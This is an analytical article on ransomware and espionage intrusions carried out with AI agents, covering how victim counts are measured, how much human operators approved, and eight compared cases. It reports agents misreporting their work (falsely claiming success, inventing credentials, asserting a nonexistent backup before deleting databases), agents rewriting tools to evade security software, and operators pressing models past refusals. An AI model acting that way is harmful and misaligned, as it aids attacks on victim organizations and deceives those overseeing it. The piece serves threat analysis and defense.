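The affiliates used AI agents to "target an estimated 62 organizations", according to a summary in The Hacker News. This is a much smaller claim than saying that ransomware locked the files of 62 organizations, though a reader could easily confuse the two. A victim count for a ransomware campaign may refer to any of five things, and the five numbers can differ widely.

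Suppose a crew finds 50 companies that run the same remote-support software and tries to break into all of them. It gets into 20 and copies files from eight. It then encrypts the computers of five companies, four of those eight and one where it had failed to copy files, so it has nine companies to extort. Three pay, and it names the other six on a leak site. To look more successful, it also lists a company it never attacked, using files bought from another criminal.

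| Count | Organizations included | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Those the attackers selected or tried to enter, whether or not they succeeded | 50 |
| Compromised | Those whose systems the attackers entered | 20 |
| Robbed of data | Those from which the attackers copied files | 8 |
| Encrypted | Those whose files the ransomware locked | 5 |
| Named on a leak site | Those the criminals listed publicly | 7 |

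An article about this crew could accurately give any of these numbers if it explained which one it was using. The numbers are also hard to work out from one another, because one of the encrypted companies lost no data and one of the listed companies never had the crew on its network.

### What the 62 refers to

The published wording supports reading 62 only as the number of organizations targeted. Infobae, relying on Paubox's summary, says the servers held data on 62 organizations. That data could be anything from a company's name on a list of targets to a copy of its payroll.

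The affiliates clearly got into some of the 62, since SOCRadar describes what they did inside victims' networks, but neither wording shows how many. The closest figure for encryption is the six victims whose files the affiliates planned to lock on 1 October. Infosecurity Magazine reported that listings on INC's leak site nearly tripled from October to November. Some of the 62 could be among them, but there is no way to check without the organizations' names.

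The summaries of the case give the number but not the method. SOCRadar may have counted entries in the AI-managed knowledge bases, perhaps along with stolen credentials and folders of files. This would take some judgment, which may be why the figure is an estimate. An internet address doesn't always reveal who owns a server, and two entries may refer to one company under different names. It can also be unclear which organizations to count. If the operators broke into a cPanel server that hosts 30 firms' websites, the count could be one for the hosting company alone, or 31 with the firms included.

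Infobae reports that 36 of the 62 organizations (58%) were in the United States and nine (14.5%) were in health care or pharmaceuticals. It does not divide the other 26 by country or the other 53 by industry. Whoever compiled these figures must have known where the organizations were and what many of them did, so SOCRadar could probably identify most of them by name.

A US majority is normal for ransomware, so it is weak evidence that the operators preferred American victims. The health care figure is a share of targeted organizations, so the nine hospitals or drug companies it counts did not necessarily lose patient data.

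### How far counts diverge in other cases

In April 2026 Check Point Research described an attack in which an affiliate of The Gentlemen tried to install SystemBC, tunneling malware that connects infected computers to a server from which attackers direct them. The server in this case had more than 1,570 victims, while The Gentlemen had publicly claimed a little over 320.

The 1,570 computers infected with SystemBC do not show that The Gentlemen had nearly five times as many victims as it claimed. Check Point says it has no evidence to determine how the malware relates to the group. SystemBC may be part of the group's standard equipment, or this affiliate may just have liked using it. Other ransomware attackers use it too, so many of the infections may have nothing to do with The Gentlemen. Check Point thinks most of the infected computers belong to companies and other organizations, because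 attackers usually install SystemBC during intrusions they direct by hand. But several of the computers could belong to the same company.

The organization in Check Point's investigation may not be among the 1,570, because its security software blocked SystemBC. The affiliate still encrypted its network, so the server's list may omit a victim of The Gentlemen's ransomware. The list may also include hundreds of organizations that the group never attacked.

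The leak site is also incomplete, because The Gentlemen uses it to publish data from victims who refuse to pay. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. If The Gentlemen's victims paid at the estimated 2025 rate of 28% and the group listed all the others, 320 listings would mean about 440 victims.

The security company Group-IB reports that The Gentlemen kept a database of about 14,700 Fortinet firewalls that attackers had already exploited, plus 969 working VPN logins. Group-IB counted far fewer organizations that the group had attacked, about 94. If the database is accurate, the owners of all those firewalls were compromised, even where nobody went further into the network. Attackers who automate the first break-in can get into thousands of devices and decide later which networks to pursue.

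Even a single security company can publish several numbers for one campaign. CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that Vapor Panda, a Chinese-linked espionage group, had used AI agents against more than 200 organizations in 11 days. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) says the attackers compromised about 140 of them, including intrusions in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence, but its headline calls the 140 "targets". CrowdStrike confirmed attacker activity inside only nine organizations, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

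In the same proportions, about 43 of 62 targeted organizations would have been compromised, but only three would have confirmed activity inside. The campaigns are too different for this to be a serious estimate, but it shows how much the count depends on the standard of proof.

Comparisons between campaigns can mislead in the same way. On the day SOCRadar published its findings, agencies from the United States, Germany and Britain issued an advisory about SafePay, another ransomware group. SafePay had compromised at least 600 critical infrastructure organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SafePay Has Compromised 600 Critical Infrastructure Victims Worldwide* (2026). That is almost ten times 62, but it covers a whole group's break-ins over more than two years, while the 62 are the targets that SOCRadar linked to the affiliates behind seven servers.

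### Azazel's victims

Azazel, the affiliate who cheated The Gentlemen, put his victims on his own leak site, LEAKNED, so a count from the group's leak site would include none of them. In its report of 5 October 2026, CloudSEK described two exposed servers that held folders for more than two dozen victims in six countries, including logistics companies, insurers and drug companies. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in one attack Azazel had an AI coding assistant send commands to a compromised machine on the victim's network.

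News accounts differ on what Azazel did to these two dozen organizations. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* says he attacked them, IntelFusions says he broke into them, and Infosecurity Magazine says he extorted funds from them. The last claim is the strongest, and it is probably overstated if it means that all of them paid, since most ransomware victims don't.

Reports also differ on where the stolen data came from. IntelFusions reports that roughly 6 terabytes were stolen from all the victims on the two servers combined, whereas Infosecurity Magazine attributes 6 terabytes to the attack on a single medical-imaging company. If both are right, nearly all the data came from that company, and some of the other folders may have held very little. The count of two dozen folders would then not reliably show how many organizations suffered a serious theft.

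Even five counts can miss serious harm, as one of Azazel's attacks shows. According to ITPro, he copied more than 120,000 records from a government-linked financial registry and then deleted its live database. The registry would count as a victim of data theft but not of encryption, even though deletion can be worse because no key can restore the data.

Another attack raises the same problem as the cPanel example. Azazel used one access token stolen from an online software company to reach more than 150 databases belonging to the company and its clients. A list of victims might count this as one organization, but each client whose data he could read could reasonably consider itself a victim.

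### Why 62 could be too high or too low

The affiliates probably entered fewer than 62 organizations, but they may well have attacked more than that.

Attackers' files can list many organizations that they never breached. These may include the owners of the SonicWall devices in the INC and Gentlemen affiliates' plans. A very broad count of the Rhysida affiliate's targets would include the owner of every web address in the unsuccessful scan that IntelFusions describes. SOCRadar evidently used a narrower standard, because 62 is a small number for operators who exploited edge systems "at scale". The estimate probably leaves out organizations that they only scanned.

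Stolen documents can also add names to a list of victims. A law firm's files mention its clients, and a supplier's contracts mention the hospitals that buy from it. If an AI agent compiled the list from such files, it could easily include a company whose network the attackers never entered. Researchers would probably catch the obvious cases, but they may not have time to trace every name to its source.

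Some entries may record real victims that other people attacked. SOCRadar believes the actor supplied infrastructure to partners, who may have kept their own records on the same servers. The partners' victims would count among everyone the servers were used against, but AI agents may not have carried out those intrusions.

The estimate could be too low. The affiliates may have deleted some victims' folders after negotiations ended, or broken into some networks by hand, leaving no trace in the agents' sessions. They may also have had servers that the researchers didn't find. Azazel, for example, had a 29-terabyte server for incoming data and a separate 22-terabyte one for long-term storage, which ITPro says was meant to hold the proceeds of multiple campaigns. Someone who found only the first could have missed his earlier victims.

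Leak sites can't reliably fill such gaps. Most of the Aur0ra affiliate's victims had not appeared on one, according to NetNewsLedger. Listings can also come late. DeadLock, another ransomware group, published most of its third-quarter victims in one batch in July, and they were apparently older cases, according to Help Net Security. N0n claimed 180 victims in November but had named only 124 by the time Comparitech published its count, because it often announces a victim's industry and country a week before the name.

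Other listings may be invented. Paubox's *New ransomware group 0APT claims hundreds of victims* reports that 0APT claimed about 200 victims within its first week, but researchers found no evidence that any of the attacks had happened. Paubox reports elsewhere that The Gentlemen had claimed 328 attacks by April 2026, of which 24 were confirmed. The other 304 may still be real, because many organizations would rather not admit that criminals got into their systems.

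## What "AI-executed, human-approved" means

SOCRadar calls the affiliates' way of working an "AI-executed, human-approved operating structure", as quoted by The Hacker News. An operator reviewed the agent's steps, but the phrase leaves unclear how much that operator decided. It could describe someone who studied each command before it ran or someone who skimmed the results.

### Four roles in an intrusion

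Any intrusion involves choosing a target, choosing the next step, approving it and carrying it out. A person working alone does all four and hardly notices that they are separate tasks. With an AI agent, different parties can do each one.

Either the agent or a person may choose a step that is "AI-executed, human-approved". Suppose an agent has just entered the network of a manufacturer that a person picked. If the agent proposes looking for the file server and the person agrees, the agent both chooses the step and carries it out. If the person tells the agent to look for the file server, the agent only carries out the step.

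The clearest part of the affiliates' case is that the agents carried out the steps. The operators may also have typed some commands in other programs, and the sessions would not include those commands.

A person also seems to have settled on each target before the agent started, because the prompts were specific to each victim, but it is less clear who. The Gentlemen's core team, which assigns targets to affiliates, selects them mainly by how the targets' FortiGate firewalls are configured, according to Help Net Security's *GentleKiller targets more than 400 security processes across 48 products* (2026). An affiliate who gets a victim this way has little say in the choice. A scan for vulnerable edge systems can also produce a list of targets, and an agent may have helped compile one, since the affiliates' system included scouting tools.

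Choosing the next step is the hardest role to assign to either the agents or the operators. An agent picks each action based on the result of the last one, so the agents must have made many small choices. But the intrusions all followed much the same course, which suggests that the order of the main stages came from the operators or their software. Operators can also redirect an agent partway through an intrusion. Help Net Security reports that in the Aur0ra group's intrusions, one operator told an agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and find quieter methods.

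According to SOCRadar, the operator's role was to approve steps. What this involved depends on what counts as approval and as a step.

### Phantom and the word "autonomous"

Phantom's full name, which The Hacker News gives as "Autonomous Red Team Kill Chain Framework", seems to contradict SOCRadar's description. A red team is a group of testers who attack an organization with its permission, and a kill chain is the series of stages in an attack. Phantom is reportedly meant for this kind of testing, but the affiliates used it in real intrusions.

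"Autonomous" and "human-approved" can both be accurate. Phantom's name describes what the software can do without a person typing each command, while SOCRadar's phrase describes how the operators used it. Ordinary agent software allows the same combination. Docker's *Permissions* describes software in which an agent's author can make "autonomous" the default mode, so that the agent takes every action without asking, but a user can choose a stricter mode instead. The author's label therefore doesn't show how a given user runs the agent.

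People also use "autonomous" for attacks in which a person did quite a lot. The security company Sysdig used the word for the agent behind JadePuffer, a ransomware attack covered in ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. A person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim, and the agent did the rest. Phantom's agents may have had similar abilities, with an operator checking their work.

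Calling a system "autonomous" also doesn't mean that it works well. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) describes another "autonomous" framework, whose agents run large attacks with little human input. Check Point researchers found that these agents still fail and falsely report success. Phantom's makers may also have wanted an impressive name, especially if they planned to offer the system to partners.

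### Approval before an action and review after it

SOCRadar uses the word "approved", but The Hacker News explains the phrase as meaning that the operator "reviews every step". Approval normally comes before an action, while a review can come afterwards. For example, an operator who has to approve a noisy network scan can stop it before it runs. If the operator only reviews the scan later, the victim's security team may already have an alert, and the operator can only tell the agent not to do it again.

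The Rhysida affiliate's notes told the agent not to test stolen credentials without the operator's approval, according to IntelFusions. This was only a written instruction, so it depended on the model following it. Agent software can enforce the same rule by holding an action until the user responds.

OpenCode can hold actions in this way, but by default it runs most of them without asking for approval, according to its documentation. When it does ask, the user can approve that one request, approve similar requests for the rest of the session, or reject it. According to newer OpenCode documentation, the software saves a standing approval for the whole project.

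How the affiliates set up their copy is not publicly known. With the default settings, the operator would have seen most actions only after the agent had taken them. With standing approvals, one click could have approved a long series of later actions, and the operator might not have looked at them all.

### Single commands and whole stages

A "step" could be a single command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. It could also be a whole stage, such as mapping the network, which may take dozens of commands. Together with the timing, this gives four kinds of human control:

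| | Single commands | Whole stages |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The operator can block any command | The operator decides whether a stage begins, and the agent then works through it alone |
| After the action | The operator sees each result and can correct the next command | The operator reads about the finished stage and decides what comes next |

Someone could describe approving each stage or approving each command as reviewing every step, but the two require very different amounts of attention. An operator who approves stages might make half a dozen decisions in an intrusion and leave the agent alone for an hour at a time, while one who approves every command has to stay at the screen.

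SOCRadar's phrase "every step" suggests closer supervision than some other attackers have used. In the Aur0ra intrusions, people broke in and deployed the ransomware, while the agents did most of the work in between with little input. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Rhysida affiliate kept control of targeting, scope and sensitive actions. Help Net Security reports that an operator in another case, known as BOSSAI, let several tools run without approval prompts.

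The public record establishes that a person wrote the prompts and followed the work, but not whether approval came before or after the actions, or whether it covered individual commands or whole stages. The operators probably used a mixture. "Approved" would be an odd word for someone who only read reports afterwards, but approving every command would make an agent much less convenient. An operator might agree to each stage in advance, let the agent run most commands, and read the results before starting the next stage.

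### Two operators with the same label

Suppose Alex and Sam each direct an agent that proposes 60 actions in a session. Alex approves all 60, while Sam rejects six, including one that would probably set off an alarm and one that would search the same server twice. The label "AI-executed, human-approved" would apply to both sessions.

Replacing Alex with a program that always clicks "yes" would not change the session. Replacing Sam with it would let the agent take the six rejected actions, and much of what followed would probably change, because each action depends on earlier results. The alarm alone might end the intrusion. Sam therefore contributes something during the session that Alex does not, although Alex may have contributed a lot by writing the prompt.

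The number of rejections doesn't show which of them is more careful. Alex may have read all 60 proposals and found nothing wrong with them, perhaps because a better prompt led to better proposals. Sam may be rejecting proposals out of confusion.

It would help to know how long each of them took to answer. The security company Bitdefender used timing this way after a September attack on a group of British schools, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026). When a command failed, the next version usually came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the change was small or large. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

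Investigators could also measure how long approvals took. Someone who accepts a page of proposed commands after one second has not read it. The affiliates' session records may contain these times, but the public accounts give neither response times nor a rejection rate.

If the software waits for approval, the intrusion stops when Alex goes to bed, even if Alex always says yes. This limits how many networks one person can attack at once, and it gives a crew that trusts its agents a reason to stop requiring approval for each action.

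### Why the message count does not measure human effort

The 8,257 logged messages average about 62 per session, but this count doesn't measure steps or approvals. An agent's message may contain several actions or only a comment on the last result. An operator may approve an action by clicking a button, which may not add a message, or approve a whole stage by typing "go ahead."

The count is therefore a poor measure of how hard the operators worked. Reading all 8,257 messages would have taken about 23 hours at ten seconds each, or 275 hours (nearly seven 40-hour weeks) at two minutes each. They may also have skipped most of the messages and read only the agent's summaries.

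### Was the AI only a tool?

SOCRadar's label "AI-executed, human-approved" doesn't establish that the operator understood each step, could have refused it, or could have done the work alone. All three would have to be true to conclude that the AI was only a tool because a person approved every step.

An operator can approve a step without understanding it. Hyrax, a vendor's blog, relays a case from Gambit Security in which an operator did not know which of a victim's databases mattered most. He asked the model, which ranked them and identified the two the business most needed. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, goes further in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*, saying that a person without the expertise to break into a network could tell an AI to target a company and hold its data hostage. Inglis is on the board of Semperis, which published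 the report in the headline, but Gambit's case makes his concern plausible.

People can meaningfully approve work they only partly understand. A homeowner can agree to a plumber's plan without knowing how to solder a pipe. The INC and Gentlemen operators wrote a separate prompt for each victim and logged what worked against EDR, so they probably understood at least the purpose of most steps, which is enough to make their approval meaningful. But the AI was still more than a tool, because in Gambit's case the model supplied a judgment that the operator could not make himself.

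The operators also probably could not have refused every step. If OpenCode ran most commands without asking, many steps were over before anyone could object. Someone who has agreed 50 times in a row may also stop thinking about the answer. But the operators could have refused the intrusion as a whole by never writing the prompt, or by closing the program at any time. When a model refused a request, the operator sometimes insisted.

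The affiliates spent $23,900 on AI models, which is a reason to doubt that they could have done the work alone, since people rarely pay that much for help they don't need. Sophos also thinks AI can reduce the technical skill an attack requires, according to Help Net Security.

Affiliates broke into networks for years without AI agents, and some who use AI are highly skilled. Muncaster reports that CloudSEK rated one of Azazel's attacks "well above standard affiliate tradecraft". Azazel used an AI coding assistant in that attack. So using an agent doesn't show that an attacker needs one. It is unclear how skilled the INC and Gentlemen operators were.

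The answer may also depend on the number of intrusions. Suppose an intrusion takes a skilled person 40 hours by hand, or four hours with an agent. Ten intrusions would take ten working weeks by hand and one week with the agent, and over ten weeks some targets would probably install the fix that keeps the attacker out. The operator could therefore have done any one of them without the agent, but perhaps not all ten.

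The AI might still have been a tool even if the operators could not have managed without it, just as a crane is a tool even though people need one to lift a steel beam. The problem with calling the AI "only a tool" is that it suggests the AI made little difference or made no choices of its own.

That description fits some cases better than this one. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) describes an operation with more than 900 successful exploits. Claude helped the attacker understand and repair code, while a separate program, Bissa scanner, did the scanning and exploitation. In the INC and Gentlemen intrusions, the agents worked inside victims' networks and chose at least some of their actions there.

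The "only a tool" argument also confuses responsibility with capability. The operators are responsible for the intrusions because they directed agents at organizations they had no right to enter. They would be just as responsible if they had understood only half the steps and could not have carried out any of them. Similarly, someone who sends a burglar into a house is responsible for the break-in even if they can't pick a lock.

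An agent's capability depends on how much it can do without correction, which human approval alone does not measure. Alex and Sam are equally responsible for their break-ins. But if all 60 actions Alex accepted were sensible and most worked, the agent hardly needed Alex after the first prompt, and another crew could run it unsupervised.

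## Other intrusions run with AI agents, and what the agents added

Researchers have described at least seven other attacks in which an AI agent, or something that behaved like one, did much of the work. The attackers supervised their agents to very different degrees. At one end, a person seems to have picked every task, and at the other, the researchers saw no sign of anyone directing the agent after the attack began.

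One way to compare the cases is by who took each of the four roles in the intrusion, from choosing the target to carrying out the steps. The comparison also depends on the quality of the evidence, because some researchers read the agents' session records while others had only the commands that reached a victim's machines.

### A person choosing each task

The September 2026 attack on a group of British schools probably involved the most human direction. An affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM broke into one school, then connected the schools' separate Windows networks so that accounts from one worked on another. The timing of the commands suggests that a person probably chose the tasks while a model handled the retries.

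In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu points to another sign that the attacker used a model. The commands for the schools' backup software contained details that did not match the maker's documentation, a typical mistake for a model working from memory.

Bitdefender, which investigated the attack, never saw the machine the attacker worked from and doesn't know which model the attacker used. It cannot rule out that a person was copying error messages into a chatbot and copying the answers back. The gaps between retries were 40 seconds or more, long enough to do this. If that is what happened, there was no agent, and the person approved every command by pasting it. The schools case is therefore fairly good evidence that a ransomware attacker used AI during an intrusion, but we can learn little from it about what an agent can do.

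The evidence is more direct for a suspected affiliate of The Gentlemen who used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, at six organizations in late June 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that Gambit Security linked the same operator to two earlier compromises and tied the activity to The Gentlemen with medium confidence. The victims included an Australian energy utility and companies in finance, manufacturing and IT services.

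This operator chose the main tasks and Claude chose many of the commands, but it is not clear whether the operator approved each command individually. Claude mapped the networks and identified the servers that held files, backups and login data. It also ranked one victim's databases by importance. The operator then asked for copies, and Claude prepared two, one of which the operator took.

At the Australian utility, Claude tried to change the firewall's settings. When its first attempts failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded it again, and the firewall became unreachable. This was bad for the utility and probably for the attacker too, since an unresponsive firewall is likely to bring a technician. Either the operator approved the upload without preventing the mistake, or Claude went ahead alone and nobody had a chance to prevent it.

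Claude also left descriptions of its work in victims' systems, including labels that could give away an attack. A developer would welcome such notes in a program, but a person paying close attention during an intrusion would probably have removed them.

### A person setting the limits

The Rhysida affiliate seems to have given agents more autonomy. Agents handled reconnaissance and built tools, while the affiliate kept control of targets, scope and sensitive actions. The evidence comes from the affiliate's own notes and session data.

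The affiliate's victims were in Brazil, Europe, India, Indonesia and the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and the stolen data included identity documents and banking details from education and health care organizations. It is hard to say how much the agents contributed. One flaw in Metabase, a program for analyzing business data, let the affiliate access databases in several countries as an administrator. The affiliate also guessed passwords on a large scale, which attackers have done with ordinary scripts for years.

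The INC and Gentlemen affiliates probably belong close to the Rhysida affiliate in this ordering. They reviewed every step, so their control may have been tighter than the Rhysida affiliate's or about the same.

The operators of Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora) left more of the work to agents. People handled the break-in and the ransomware themselves. In between, agents given a VPN login, a target and an objective mapped the network, searched documents and backups for passwords, and moved from computer to computer. Help Net Security reports that Sophos found the agents gained control of the Windows domain in some networks, and that three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. Few other cases connect an agent's work so directly to a named victim.

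CloudSEK (2026) describes a smaller role for AI in the same group's attacks. It found that one operator gained deep access at 17 of more than 20 victims in nine countries. It says the operator used Cursor, an AI coding assistant, to plan attacks, mostly in the final weeks. Gambit's six weeks of session logs show Cursor doing more hands-on work at ten organizations, according to OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks*.

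The two accounts may describe different parts of the same material. But Gambit's logs cover only about half as many organizations as CloudSEK counted, so agents should not be credited with all 17 cases of deep access. The operator had a well-practiced routine for taking over Windows networks and evidently needed little help with it.

The Aur0ra case also has the best public evidence that someone paid a ransom. CloudSEK recovered a key from the ransomware, used it to read a negotiation that had ended in a settlement, and traced the payment with help from TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. In the fastest of the listed cases, the victim appeared on the leak site barely two weeks after the operator's recorded access.

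### Occasional check-ins

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude and later attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code to attack them. Claude then looked for weaknesses, tested them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

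Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the campaign, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic measured. If it counted commands, the people's share should be far below 10%, since they typed very little. Choosing the targets and building the system might account for more than 20% if it weighted tasks by importance. The number of decision points is more informative, although it presumably leaves out smaller decisions.

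The attackers succeeded in only a few cases. Claude sometimes invented passwords or reported public information as secret. Someone had to catch these errors, so the people behind the campaign may have spent more time checking results than the four to six decisions suggest.

Anthropic could see every request that went through its own service, so it had very good evidence of what Claude did. Outsiders can't inspect those records, though, and critics said the report had too little detail for experts to confirm it, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. Anthropic first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day after publication to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* repeats the original figure, which greatly overstates the speed.

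The operator of the 2026 campaign that Malbear Labs calls Operation Snowball was even less involved. An agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecom provider and organizations hosted on its systems. The operator set the range of addresses to attack, put three machines off limits and followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many of the operator's other messages were as short as "Go on" or "Stop".

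A human operator chose the target and the limits, and the agent chose nearly everything else. The agent changed its approach without instructions when security software blocked an attempt, and wrote a replacement when the software blocked a tool. Once the agent started, the operator controlled it only by reading about its work afterwards and deciding whether the work should continue.

The session transcripts are strong evidence of who directed the attack. They also show the agent extracting dozens of credential sets, but nobody has publicly confirmed its claim about patient records.

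### An agent with no visible operator

Clark (2026) calls the JADEPUFFER attack the first documented case of ransomware that a language model ran from end to end. The agent entered a server that ran Langflow, a program for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and keys. It then attacked a separate production database server. In a short period it sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code, many with comments explaining the reasons for its actions.

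The best evidence that an agent was involved is how it handled failure. After a failed login, it took 31 seconds to work out what had probably gone wrong, write a multi-part fix and send it. It responded to other errors in the same way, with a fix suited to each. It also reacted sensibly to ordinary text planted on the system, which a simple scanning program would have ignored.

"End to end" overstates what the evidence can show about the start of the attack, though the evidence for what followed is much better. ITPro reported that a person set up the infrastructure and chose the victim. Clark's team doesn't know where the database password came from and could not see the operator's instructions, so somebody may have given the agent the server's address, the password and a detailed plan.

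The attack destroyed data and was probably useless as extortion. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. However, it displayed the encryption key only once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The agent then deleted whole databases. It claimed in a comment that the data was already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

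The payment address in the ransom note also appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. The model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address belongs to a live wallet with 737 transactions, so the operator may have supplied it deliberately. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, questioned both the address and the unrecoverable data.

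An experienced affiliate reviewing the encryption step would probably have asked where the key was. This may be one reason the INC and Gentlemen affiliates, and Aur0ra's operators, kept people involved. Victims have little reason to pay a group that can't return their files, so a mistake like this could cost an affiliate much more than an hour of supervision would.

### The cases compared

The table runs from most to least human direction. The order of the third and fourth rows is the least certain.

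| Case | Who chose the target | Who chose the next step | Approval | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3AM at British schools | Presumably a person | Probably a person, with a model handling retries | Unclear | Timing and mistakes in commands | Attacker reached several schools |
| Suspected Gentlemen affiliate | A person | A person for tasks, Claude for many commands | Unclear | Requests to Claude and its actions | Six organizations entered, one firewall out of reach |
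| INC and The Gentlemen affiliates | Apparently a person | Shared | A person reviewed every step | Session records | Data theft, encryption unconfirmed |
| Rhysida affiliate | A person | Agents, within set limits | A person, for sensitive actions | Notes and session data | Data theft in education and health care |
| Aur0ra | A person | Mostly agents, between entry and encryption | People kept entry and encryption | Session logs and leak site | Three victims of agent-led work listed |
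| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Mostly Claude | Four to six critical decisions | Anthropic's own records | A few successes among about 30 targets |
| Operation Snowball | A person | The agent | Occasional check-ins | Over 70 transcripts | Telecom entered, larger claims unchecked |
| JadePuffer | Apparently a person | The agent | None seen | The agent's code | Data destroyed, no working key |

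A person seems to have chosen the target in every case, even where the agent did almost everything else. Nothing in the table suggests that agents with more autonomy do better. Aur0ra's operators handled the first and last stages themselves, and theirs is the only case with a traceable payment. But the table covers only eight cases, which involved different targets and models.

### The case for a large effect

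Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the harm that attackers cause with AI beyond what they would have caused without it. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) examines three parts of uplift: speed, scale (how many organizations an attacker can reach) and depth (how far the attacker gets into each one).

Speed is the most obvious advantage of using an AI agent. Attacks involve many failed commands, and the attacker has to read each error and try again. If a person needs ten minutes for each of 60 failures, the retries take ten hours. At JadePuffer's 31 seconds per failure, they take 31 minutes, which leaves the victim much less time to notice the attack.

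Anthropic describes intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. In one, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours, or roughly one set a minute, and agents did nearly all of the work. The agents probably saved more time by working out where the tokens were and how to use them than by copying them, since an ordinary script can copy just as fast.

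Agents also let one person attack several networks at once. The Snowball operator could leave for hours while the agent kept working, and Vapor Panda's agents reportedly targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days. An operator who reviews every step loses some of this advantage, but the INC and Gentlemen affiliates may still have gained a good deal, since reading a result usually takes less time than producing it.

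A less obvious benefit of agents is that they keep records between sessions. A person who returns to a network after two weeks has to remember which passwords worked and what they tried last. The Rhysida affiliate's agents read this from project files, and Claude wrote similar documentation in the 2025 espionage campaign. Criminal crews could always keep notes, but agents do it with almost no effort from the crew, and another member can use the notes to take over a half-finished intrusion.

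Sysdig and Anthropic both claim that attackers now need less skill. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run an operation like JadePuffer. Anthropic argues that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Sysdig sells security software and Anthropic sells AI models.

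AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives better evidence on this point. It describes a campaign against FortiGate firewalls by a Russian-speaking person or small group with low-to-medium technical ability. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attackers compromised more than 600 devices in over 55 countries. They took complete collections of passwords from some organizations' Windows networks and tried to get into backup systems. AWS thinks this would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team.

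Agents can also help attackers improve their tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. Sophos believes that the Aur0ra group used AI to test its tools against EDR, then gave similar tools to its associates. If so, some attackers benefit from AI without using an agent in the intrusion. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates' mixed results against EDR suggest that this kind of help doesn't reliably get attackers past it.

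### The case for a modest effect

The same Amazon report contains some of the best arguments on the other side. The attackers found login pages exposed to the internet and tried common passwords on devices that did not ask for a second proof of identity. They did not exploit any flaws in the firewalls. People have guessed passwords this way for decades, and scanning for login pages doesn't require AI either.

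When the attackers tried anything harder, they mostly failed. They wrote in their notes that organizations had already fixed the flaws, or that an attack did not fit the version of the software. They could not repair a failed exploit, even with AI plans that Amazon considered technically accurate. When a network had good defenses, they moved on to an easier one. Amazon concludes that AI made them more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, but added little to their skill.

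The AI in this campaign mostly wrote tools, plans and commands, so the case is better evidence about AI assistance than about agents that run an intrusion themselves. Amazon counted devices, and one organization could own several, so the number of victim organizations was probably below 600.

The other cases also depend heavily on old weaknesses. Snowball's agent used flaws with catalogue numbers from 2013 and 2020, and a newer one that the maker had fixed in August. JadePuffer's agent used a flaw from 2021 and a default key that had been public since 2020. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates used the old SimpleHelp flaw and a reused password. A competent person could have used any of these without an agent.

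According to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, Reuters reviewed the Aur0ra chats and found that many commands failed at first and that the operators refined their instructions until some worked. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that the agent did not always reach its objectives. This suggests that the operators contributed a lot, and that someone who didn't know what to ask for would have done worse.

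However, failed attempts are weaker evidence against the usefulness of agents than they may seem, because an agent can make many attempts with little effort from the attacker. Suppose each attempt on a random organization has a 2% chance of success. A person who makes 10 attempts has about an 18% chance of breaching at least one organization. An agent that makes 100 has about an 87% chance, even though it is no better at any single attempt and fails about 98 times. A mediocre agent can therefore be very useful to an attacker who doesn't care which organization they breach.

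The calculation only works for attacks on many organizations. If a company has fixed the flaw and nobody there reuses passwords, 100 versions of the same attack will all fail. Repeated attempts also set off alarms. Agents should therefore help most with the indiscriminate attacks that ransomware affiliates often make, and least against a chosen organization with good defenses.

### The British agency's assessment

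The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC drew on incidents from several sectors. Many of the reports involved agent systems designed for authorized security testing, as Phantom reportedly was.

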